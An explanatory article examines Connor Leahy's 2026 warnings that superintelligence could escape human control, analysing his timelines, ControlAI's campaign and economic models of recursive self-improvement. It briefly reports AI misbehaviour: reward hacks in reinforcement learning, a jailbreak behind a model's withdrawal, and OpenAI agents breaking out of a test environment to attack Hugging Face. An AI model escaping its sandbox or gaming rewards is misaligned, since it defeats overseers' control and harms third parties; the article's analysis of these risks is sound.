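# Connor Leahy's July 2026 warning that superintelligence could escape human control by 2027

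## Who is Connor Leahy, and what is superintelligence?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that acts on its own and outperforms both individuals and groups of people at essentially every task. No such system exists yet. Leahy is the US executive director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies governments to prevent one from being built. In July 2026, he warned that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027 and that humans would be unable to control it.

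### Leahy's career

In 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a text for a few sentences or, at best, a few paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model at first, and Leahy, then a student, set up the training of a similar one in his dormitory room. He made a partial copy from the outside, without taking OpenAI's program apart, although Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, a 2026 broadcast interview, describes this as reverse-engineering. Leahy said in the interview that he had hoped to understand such a system by making one, but still couldn't understand it after he learned to make it.

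GPT-2 wrote poorly by present standards, but Leahy was struck by how it had learned, as he recalls in *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, an episode of the Modern CTO podcast. Earlier AI had made some sense to him, because engineers who wanted a program to play Go had it play a lot of Go. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on books, web pages, news and poems with no particular task in mind, and it picked up more patterns as engineers gave it more text and computing power. Leahy had assumed there was plenty of time before AI became dangerous, but after GPT-2 he thought there was less.

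In July 2020, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and publish the result for anyone to download. In June 2021 they released GPT-J, then the largest open model of its type. Leahy's official ControlAI biography, *Connor Leahy*, credits the group with the first open-source large language models, though "some of the first" would be safer, since OpenAI had already published GPT-2 in full. He spent his early career making this technology more accessible and has hands-on experience building it, though at a far smaller scale than today's leading companies.

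Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*, and most of the early staff came from EleutherAI. The London company set out to research alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Conjecture said its first investors included the founders of the payments company Stripe, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed later that year. Leahy ran Conjecture until March 2026, when he announced that the project was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had already advised.

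### ControlAI

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 and is its chief executive. ControlAI's *About Us* describes it as a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax status that lets an organisation lobby freely but gives its donors no tax deduction. ControlAI drafts bills, makes videos and runs advertisements, but its main activity is briefing politicians. It has close ties to Conjecture. Adam Shimi, one of Conjecture's early researchers, works on policy at ControlAI, and Alfour helped write its fundraising appeal.

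Miotti, Amadori and Alfour make that appeal in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, which is unusually frank about how the organisation operates. ControlAI ran three campaigns in its first months, one of them against deepfakes, and since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk that superintelligence wipes out humanity. It counts the lawmakers who sign its statement and the public declarations they make after a briefing, but only if those declarations mention extinction or preventing superintelligence. It treats staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. The three put the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, and say these figures come mostly from gut feeling.

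ControlAI (2026) reported that it had worked through 2025 with fewer than 15 people, and that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign. According to *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website, ControlAI has now briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and has more than 125 supporters in the British parliament. Those supporters signed a statement that is milder than the campaign. In it, they say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but not for a ban.

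Donations pay for all this, but there is little public information about who gives them. The lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, has an entry for ControlAI at a Washington address. It lists donations of €110,001 to €120,000 between February and December 2025 and names one donor, Secure Future Research, whose gift falls in the same range. That sum could hardly have covered the whole group's salaries and advertising, so there must be other funders whom the entry leaves out. ControlAI does not take small donations, and it asks individuals to get in touch if they are considering giving $100,000 or more.

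Leahy leads the American campaign, which by ControlAI's count has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. He told Modern CTO that he used to be "a tech guy" but now works in politics and talks to politicians almost every day. His fear of AI is much older than his job. He traces it to his teens, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. But he speaks for an organisation with one message and one remedy, and this sometimes shows in his answers. When Democracy Now! asked about a risk rating that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had just raised, he dismissed all such ratings as marketing without offering evidence.

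### How engineers make an AI system

A programmer writes ordinary software line by line, and each line tells the computer what to do. Leahy describes modern AI as "grown rather than written". It grows as a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers and a recipe for multiplying and adding them. The numbers start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, has it guess the next word, and compares the guess with the actual next word. It then adjusts every number slightly to make the right word more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the guesses become good.

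Leahy illustrates what good guessing requires with a request for a poem about why someone loves their dog. To continue that text well, a network needs numbers that somehow capture English, poems, dogs and what people tend to say about the dogs they love. Engineers don't put any of this in by hand, and they can't read it off the finished network. Leahy often cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of what goes on inside these systems. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, so the figure is best read as a way of saying that people understand very little. When a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, there is therefore no faulty line of code to delete.

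After training a model to predict text, developers apply reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program grades the attempts, and the training adjusts the model's numbers to favour whatever did well. Leahy compares this to teaching a dog a trick with treats. He adds, in a campaigner's language, that researchers have known since the 1980s that the method yields "extremely sociopathic" systems. The underlying fault is that the training strengthens anything that raises the score, including tricks that don't do the job, which researchers call reward hacks. These are already a practical problem at the laboratories. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, says in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that fixing them will help for the next few generations of models.

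Reinforcement learning also helped to turn chatbots into agents. A chatbot answers and waits, while an agent works towards a goal over many steps. It runs a command or writes code, uses the result to choose the next step, and continues until it finishes or someone stops it. The underlying network may be the same, but an agent's output changes files, accounts or other computers, often with nobody checking each step. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the rise of agents to 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began to complete software tasks that had taken programmers hours. Superintelligence as Leahy describes it is an agent of this kind, and because it is software, its owners could run millions of copies.

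### Alignment and loss of control

People often confuse these two ideas. Patel describes the aim of alignment as "a superintelligence that actually does what we ask the way we mean it". Most of the difficulty is in "the way we mean it", since a system can follow a request literally and still defeat its purpose. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that matter.

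Today's models are imperfectly aligned, but their makers can still withdraw them, as they would a defective product. Leahy is concerned about a badly aligned system that is also more capable than the people who would have to switch it off. Extinction, the word at the centre of ControlAI's campaign, is one possible result of losing control, and the claim that it would follow needs its own argument.

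### Where the threshold lies

A forecast such as "superintelligence by 2027" depends on what would count, and the terms in use differ a good deal.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for it. Joel Beasley, the host of Modern CTO, told Leahy that AI had already reached it, because it was smarter than most people he knew on most topics. Leahy thinks such comparisons have no clear meaning yet. He said Anthropic's Claude has read far more than he ever will and is better at mathematics, but still fails at things he finds easy. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, describing the goal of the leading companies as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". It is an introduction to the subject from the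 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years.

Bensinger and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", and they expect it to follow AGI quickly. They cite Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within about a year. This precedent is suggestive at best, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner in every game, and most human work has neither. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is a stronger reason to expect a short gap between AGI and superintelligence. If the gap is long, AGI arriving in 2027 would be little reason to expect superintelligence that year.

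Leahy's strictest definition of superintelligence, which he gave to Democracy Now!, is fully autonomous systems that "can outcompete humans and groups of humans at all tasks", from commerce and engineering to military strategy. Including groups raises the bar, because an AI that outdoes any single physicist may still fall short of a laboratory with a thousand of them. On Modern CTO he spoke more loosely of systems "vastly more competent than humans on almost all relevant tasks", which omits groups and leaves room for argument about which tasks count.

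Other definitions are based on power rather than tasks. ControlAI's website describes AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which it says could arrive before 2030. For its proposed law, ControlAI borrowed wording from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Leahy paraphrases that wording as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the United States government. Christiano uses a similar threshold in the Patel interview, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. One of ControlAI's supporters proposed an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill that would make the ability to escape human oversight part of the definition. Under that wording, the claim that superintelligence could escape human control is true by definition.

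Overthrowing a government is a weaker requirement than beating all of humanity at everything, and AI could probably meet it sooner. It would take great skill at a few things, such as hacking, persuasion and planning, and would depend on how well the government had protected itself. Leahy concedes that nobody knows where the line is. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, when it is sensible to stop or crawl. The uncertainty is a reasonable argument for caution and for a broad legal definition, but it makes a dated forecast harder to check. Suppose that at the end of 2027 an AI can break into most of a government's networks but cannot run a factory. It might well be a superintelligence under the definition Leahy wants in law, but not under the one he gave on Democracy Now!

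## What did Leahy say in July 2026, and how firm was the 2027 date?

The 2027 date comes from the headline of a 2 July IBTimes UK news story about "a recent interview" with Leahy, *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027* (2026). The headline doesn't put "by 2027" in quotation marks, so the wording is the news site's, and the picture caption only calls 2027 a key year in the debate. Leahy doesn't name the year in his long interviews that summer with Democracy Now! and Modern CTO. He came closest in an interview with a German video channel, where he spoke of 18 months, but he was not talking about when superintelligence would arrive.

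The story's social media sharing links carry a different headline, which gives no year and says an AI expert warns that superintelligent AI could arrive sooner than we think. The site's editors also tagged the story "ai 2027". *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) about how superhuman AI might arrive and what could follow. The year in the story's main headline may have come from there, although a tag is weak evidence. Even for Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2027 was only the single most likely year. Their median dates, by which they saw a 50% chance, were somewhat later.

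"Whistleblower" is also an imprecise label for Leahy. Whistleblowers expose wrongdoing from inside an organisation, but Leahy made his career at groups he helped found, outside the companies he criticises. He knows people at those companies, and says he has had dinner with Dario Amodei and has often spoken with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

### Eighteen months

Leahy spoke most fully about timing in *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* ("AI researcher sounds the alarm"), a 75-minute video in German from Everlast AI. The rest of the video's title attributes to him the claim that we have 18 months left.

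The website hosting an English transcript lists the interview under October 2025, but it must be later, because Leahy discusses the American government taking Fable, an Anthropic model, off the market. Torenberg and Labenz, in *The Cognitive Revolution*, covered Fable's launch in the second week of June 2026. Leahy seems to have spoken while the model was still unavailable. When he later talked to Modern CTO, Fable was due back the same day. The German interview therefore probably took place in late June 2026 or soon after, and 18 months from then would end around the end of 2027 or the start of 2028.

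Leahy gave his timeline in the last minutes of the interview. The interviewer asked what he would regard as the point of no return, and suggested recursive self-improvement, perhaps as soon as that autumn. Leahy said that self-improvement was very close and that he expected it to go very fast. If it did, that would probably be the point of no return, and he thought this "quite possible" within 18 months. He added that it might go more slowly than he expected, in which case it would not be over yet. The video's title omits both the word "possible" and the condition that self-improvement goes fast.

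"Quite possible" could mean a chance of one in five or one in two, and it is harder to tell which because the transcript is a rough machine translation. In one passage Leahy works "at Anki", which is probably a garbled version of *an KI*, German for "on AI". German has at least two phrases that could be translated as "quite possible". *Gut möglich* tends to suggest that something is likely, while *durchaus möglich* mostly means that it could happen. The 18 months are probably translated correctly, since numbers usually survive translation better than degrees of likelihood.

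Leahy also gave odds that it was already too late. The interviewer cited a Google DeepMind paper that said the cost of any given AI capability would keep falling by at least half each year even if development stopped. He asked whether a pause at the level of Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's leading models, would then be desirable. Leahy answered that even a complete pause might not be enough, because somewhat cheaper and larger versions of those two models might do the damage. He began to put the chance of this at 30 to 40%, then said 20%, then 10 to 20%, and a moment later maybe 10%. He lowered the estimate so much within one answer that quoting any of these figures as his considered view would give a rough feeling too much weight.

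His date for superintelligence was later and vaguer. He told Everlast AI that most experts he speaks with think it possible within five years, and that his own guess was the first half of that period, or by about the end of 2028. He said some of these experts expect it to take ten years, but few expect longer. Because Leahy campaigns against superintelligence, the experts he speaks with are hardly a random sample, and their views are weak evidence of what the field thinks.

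Leahy gave no number when asked for his "p(doom)", the informal name for someone's probability that AI will end in catastrophe. He said instead that things look very bad if governments don't act, and that it is probably over soon once self-improvement arrives. He thinks the problem can be solved if governments do act. His dates therefore assume that nobody intervenes, and a law or treaty that slowed the companies down would not prove them wrong.

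### Four events with different dates

Leahy mostly distinguishes between several events that headlines about him tend to merge. In the Everlast AI interview, he gave a separate timing for each, which can be converted to approximate calendar dates.

| Event | Leahy's timing | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Fast self-improvement begins | "Quite possible" within 18 months | By the end of 2027 |
| Point of no return | Probably the same moment, if self-improvement is fast; maybe a 10% chance that it has already passed | By the end of 2027, or already past |
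| Superintelligence exists | Possible within five years, probably in the earlier half | By the end of 2028 |
| People die | Perhaps one to 20 years after losing control | Between 2028 and 2047, if control goes at the end of 2027 |

The point of no return is Leahy's term for the moment after which people can no longer prevent a loss of control. He expects it to come well before anyone dies. As he pictures it, AI becomes so good that there is never again a reason to pay a person for work that an AI can do. Office and computer work would go first, because there wouldn't be enough robots for the rest. By then the systems would be everywhere, some in open versions that anyone can copy, and the companies running them would be earning too much to want them shut down. Even after the point of no return, people might carry on for years, maintaining power stations and other infrastructure until the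 robots were ready.

This makes the point of no return very hard to check. If everyone is alive on 1 January 2028 and AI companies still appear to control their models, Leahy could maintain that the moment had passed, and there might be no observation that would settle whether he was right. Fast self-improvement is easier to test, because engineers at a laboratory would know whether an AI had designed and trained its successor without them, and whether the next one had come sooner.

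Leahy is also not quite consistent about when it becomes too late to act. In his answer about the 18 months, he says this happens when fast self-improvement starts. Elsewhere in the interview, he says it is too late once a superintelligence exists, which by his own dates could be a year later. The two statements agree only if self-improvement leads to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to step in. If that took a year or two, governments could still act after self-improvement began, and the end of 2027 would matter much less.

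The phrase "could overtake human control" in the IBTimes UK headline is closest to the point of no return. The headline is a tolerable paraphrase of what Leahy told the German channel if "by 2027" means by the end of that year. Strictly, "by 2027" means before the year begins, only six months after the story appeared, and he suggested nothing that soon. He also did not single out 2027 as the year when superintelligence will exist. The period he thought most likely includes 2027 and all of 2028.

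### July to September

On 17 July Leahy recorded a conversation with the writer Robert Wright, titled *The Ideology Behind AI* (2026). Much of it is about the people who build AI, including the circle that Amodei came from and what Leahy regards as a cult in Silicon Valley. The final chapter is titled "ASI is a worse bet than Russian roulette". With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, a player has a one in six (about 17%) chance of dying, so the comparison would imply a higher risk than that if Leahy meant it as arithmetic. He may instead have been thinking of the stakes, since a player risks only one life. Either way, the comparison is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence and doesn't indicate when that might be.

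Leahy also told Wright that the problem is "political not technical", according to a profile that accompanies the Everlast AI transcript. This seems to conflict with the German interview, where he calls control of such systems an unsolved scientific problem that might take the best minds 50 years. He presumably means that nobody will solve the scientific problem soon, so the remaining option is for politicians to stop companies from going ahead.

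His explanation of the danger changed little that year. *AI is MUTATING*, a March episode of The Peter McCormack Show (2026), already included the claim that engineers grow these systems and don't know what they will do next. But his examples changed. In early summer he cited a statement by the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, that Mythos had been able to hack into most of the agency's classified systems within hours. By August he was citing a case of AI acting without anyone's instruction, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

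When a Democracy Now! presenter asked him on 20 August how close superintelligence was, Leahy talked about this incident and gave no date. Later in the broadcast he said that many companies aim to achieve self-improvement "within the next couple of years or even months", which is a goal they may not meet.

A longer estimate appeared six days later. Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, summarised a video in which Leahy estimated that the situation would become catastrophic in two to three years, and was unsure whether the point of no return had already passed. Two to three years from then is late summer 2028 to late summer 2029. This period overlaps with the one he had given the German channel for superintelligence. Ashby's summary is also second-hand, and "catastrophic" could refer to the loss of control, to superintelligence or to its consequences,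 so the estimate does not show that he had moved his deadline back.

By early September Leahy had appeared on Equity, a podcast from the technology news site TechCrunch. The episode description in AInauten's *Superintelligence is coming. Should we let it?* opens with the Hugging Face breach, followed by the question of what happens when people can't reliably control such systems. The breach had given interviewers something more concrete than a forecast to discuss.

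### More than stronger safeguards

Leahy wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence at all. IBTimes UK understates this in its summary of the story, which describes him as "urging stronger safeguards". A safeguard is something a company adds to a system it continues to build, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking.

He used the withdrawal of Fable to explain the difference. He told Modern CTO that the White House took the model offline because people had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do what its makers have forbidden. A group of technologists objected in an open letter that every model has jailbreaks and nobody knows how to get rid of them. Leahy thought this was a very good reason to keep a dangerous product off the market. But he told Everlast AI that withdrawing a model might be enough for Mythos but would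 be useless against superintelligence, because a company could stop selling it and still have it running on a private server, and by then it would be too late.

For this reason he wants the law to apply during development. He would make it a crime to try to build superintelligence, just as it is illegal to try to build a nuclear bomb even if the attempt fails. He would also regulate the steps that lead there, above all the use of AI to build better AI. Countries, including the US and China, would sign an agreement and verify each other's compliance.

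The prohibition would not affect most AI. Leahy objects when companies answer criticism of superintelligence by pointing to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system useful in medicine. He compares this to accusing an opponent of nuclear weapons of being against electricity. He would reconsider the ban if scientists learned to control superintelligence, though he suspects this could take generations.

Leahy's timetable leaves very little time for a law or international inspections. When he spoke to Modern CTO, ControlAI's draft law was not ready to publish, and he expected it to be on the group's website within weeks or months. If the point of no return could come within 18 months, Congress would have to pass the bill and put it into force before then, and other countries would have to agree to inspections in the same period.

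### Leahy's record as a forecaster

Leahy told Everlast AI that when he was 19 or 20, which would have been around 2015, he expected AI to become a serious problem in about 2040. He abandoned that date in 2019 because of GPT-2. If superintelligence arrives before 2030, his first forecast will have been more than a decade too late, but 2040 could still be the better guess.

Leahy's judgement of GPT-2 itself has held up well. He recalls thinking that the program was very dumb but that its way of learning would become the big thing in AI, when many people, including some scientists, dismissed the results as fake or irrelevant. Today's chatbots grew out of that approach. He is telling the story afterwards, but he did act on his opinion at the time by making his own copy of the model.

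In the years between, he argued that the danger was near but didn't always say how near. In March 2023 he signed the open letter for a six-month pause, and that June he was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). One of the episode's questions was why existential risks from AI (threats to humanity's survival) might come "sooner rather than later". He had been warning of near-term catastrophe for at least three years before the 2027 headline. No such catastrophe has occurred, but "sooner" sets no deadline, so the earlier warning can't be counted as a failed or successful prediction.

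Leahy rates his own forecasting fairly highly. He told the German channel that most developments since his teens had gone roughly as he expected, with AI getting better and making more money. He had not foreseen what he calls AI psychosis, in which people fall in love with chatbots or lose touch with reality after long conversations with them, and he says it is much worse than people think. Many people in the industry could also claim to have forecast better and more profitable AI, so that forecast offers little help in judging whether he can put a date on self-improvement. His date can't be tested until the 18 months run out, around the end of 2027.

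## How could AI that does AI research lead quickly to superintelligence?

The idea behind Leahy's date goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and rejects the word "unquestionably". Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of something that intelligence can't supply. In either case, the machines would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

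Leahy told Democracy Now! that an AI only has to be as good at developing AI as the best human engineers. Its owners could then run a million copies day and night and have them build the next generation. Once they had a better AI, they could "just tell it to build an even better AI", and so on. The copying is realistic, since a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. But Leahy's account leaves out the problem that Cunningham and colleagues raise, which is that each improvement may be harder to make than the last. A million excellent engineers might take a year to make the first improvement and ten years to make the next.

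### The growth model

Economists have a standard way to weigh the growing workforce against the growing difficulty, based on Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research drives economic growth. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version for AI, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

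AI that does AI research could increase software efficiency, the amount of work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But good ideas also become scarcer. AI developers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

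1. Efficiency grows in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power r. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
2. After each doubling of efficiency, the AI workforce does twice as much research per month.
3. Time is effort divided by speed, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r - 1), times as long as the one before.

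If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice the effort, but the workforce is also twice as large, so it takes as long as the last one. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Small differences in r have large effects. The following table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that the software's efficiency doubles ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level.

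| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days | About 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | About 38 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 256 years | Over 500 years |

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, the model Leahy copied as a student, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is nine or ten doublings of training efficiency in seven years, with people doing most of the research. Nobody knows how many doublings separate an AI that matches the best engineers from a superintelligence, so ten is only an illustration.

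The six-month length of the first doubling matters as much as r, because every total in the table is proportional to it. If a million AI engineers made the first doubling in one month, ten doublings would take ten months even at r = 1, with no acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to make the same point, that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself. Progress can also start feeding on itself before anyone sees an acceleration. At r = 1.2, the second doubling would come only about three weeks sooner than at r = 1, which would be hard to notice inside a laboratory.

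Leahy expects fast self-improvement by about the end of 2027 and superintelligence by about the end of 2028. If getting from one to the other took ten doublings, fitting them into that year would require the first to take under four months at r = 2, under two months at r = 1.2, and about five weeks at r = 1. His dates therefore require either a high r or a very fast first doubling.

### Estimates of r

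Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the research effort that produced it. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Both efficiency and research effort are hard to measure.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) first used the number of published papers to measure research effort. This gave a central estimate of 1.89 for language models. But counting only language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as a network design trick that language model developers took from computer vision.

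They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers after November 2022. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, research inputs grew a little over threefold a year, while training efficiency grew about threefold, which makes r roughly 0.96. The two methods therefore give answers on opposite sides of the threshold for the same technology. OpenAI also draws on academic research, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly, so including academia would raise this second estimate of r.

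*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mainly measures how fast AI becomes cheaper to run, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on a given set of chips. The main evidence is the falling price of open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. This evidence and three estimates of training efficiency together suggest that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r comes out at 1.07.

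Tadepalli compares this result with earlier estimates, including those by Eth and Davidson, by Erdil and colleagues, and in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). The last column below shows the formula's result for each estimate, again assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
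| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 21 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 34 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 38 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 49 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 10 years |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1 to 4 | 15 to 60 months |

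Most of the central figures are above 1, which gives some support to Leahy, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also share data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent measurements would be. A reader commenting under Davidson and Houlden's paper complains that half the inputs to one of its other estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worries that the formal presentation makes such numbers look firmer than they are.

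Tadepalli adds a second condition: AI must take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined. Published estimates of that rate range from about 9% to more than threefold a year.

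Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By their rough calculation, the feedback would be strong enough if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15%. Even if engineers' generous reports of their own speed-up are right, the gain since early 2025 has been about 9% a point. The researchers expect that figure to rise as models improve, so today's level doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion soon.

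### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to train trial models and find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only about 10% to final training runs. A million AI engineers would produce many more ideas, but with a fixed supply of chips they would have no more capacity to test them, and running the AI engineers would also use some of those chips.

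Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research money goes on computing, and assume that labour and computing can partly replace each other. In that case, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding hardware raises research output by only about 26%. This cuts the effective value of r to a third of what it was, which takes all their central estimates below 1. If r was originally 1.89, their highest figure, ten doublings would then take about ten years instead of 21 months.

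That calculation still lets output grow without limit as AI labour grows, but another common formula caps it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through a version in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would still be a dramatic increase, and it might last long enough to produce something dangerous before the shortage of chips slowed progress.

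There is only poor evidence about which formula is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily laboratories can replace computing with labour. Its main model suggests that this is fairly easy, so limited computing need not stop an intelligence explosion. A second version, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, suggests that extra labour achieves little without more computing. Both results come from the same scarce data, and they differ because of what each model counts as an experiment.

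Past improvements give another reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow if hardware stays fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested historical innovations and found that most had small benefits. Most of the gain came from two changes that help more as computing grows: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Henry Josephson, 2025) adds that the improvements that help large models most also need the most computing to find and check. If this continues to hold, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would soon have less to gain from better algorithms.

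One reasonable reply is that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Another is that past researchers had little reason to look for methods that work well on limited hardware, because they expected more hardware every year. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A third is that the ratio of computing to researchers has changed enormously over the history of AI without research stopping, although this reply is weaker if research is limited by how many experiments can be run at close to the size of the largest models.

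In practice, the supply of hardware is growing too. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to another estimate in the review by Cunningham and colleagues, and more capable AI brings in money to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback in a simulation. In its simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors. This answers the claim that limited computing power must prevent an explosion, but six years is much longer than Leahy allows. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, so the computing objection is a stronger argument against his date than against the possibility of an explosion.

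### Steps that have to happen in order

A million researchers can't do a million months of work in one month if each step depends on the result of the last. Ho and Whitfill imagine an infinite number of copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and point out that they still wouldn't make infinite progress in five minutes because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The simple growth model has no such limit. When r is above 1, it predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which no real laboratory could achieve. If r = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, all of them would happen in less than 21 months.

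Economists often allow for a milder form of the problem, in which researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Suppose doubling the workforce raises the pace of discovery by only 41%, and r, as measured from past growth rates, is still 2. Ten doublings would then take 31 months instead of 20. Duplication slows the explosion in this case but doesn't prevent it.

Waiting for experiments is harder to avoid. If each generation of AI needed a three-month training run, four generations would take at least a year, however many engineers were available. That minimum isn't fixed, because better algorithms could shorten the runs and some improvements don't require a new model. Still, an intelligence explosion that took weeks would require nearly all of these delays to disappear, so a process of a year or more is more plausible.

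### Research judgement

AI could become excellent at writing and running experiments but remain poor at choosing which ones are worth doing, a skill researchers call "taste". Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, although the simplest growth models imply that some number would. By the same reasoning, no number of copies of a mediocre AI would do better research than Radford either.

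If AI can do only some research tasks, the tasks left to people limit total output. In Tadepalli's model, an unlimited supply of AI labour that can do half of all research tasks raises research output at most about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. These figures assume that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little on others. If it can't, the limits fall to twofold and tenfold.

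Those ceilings rise as AI takes over more tasks, and Tadepalli estimates that this is happening more than fast enough. The estimate uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The cost of AI labour therefore looks like a more likely constraint than the range of tasks it can do.

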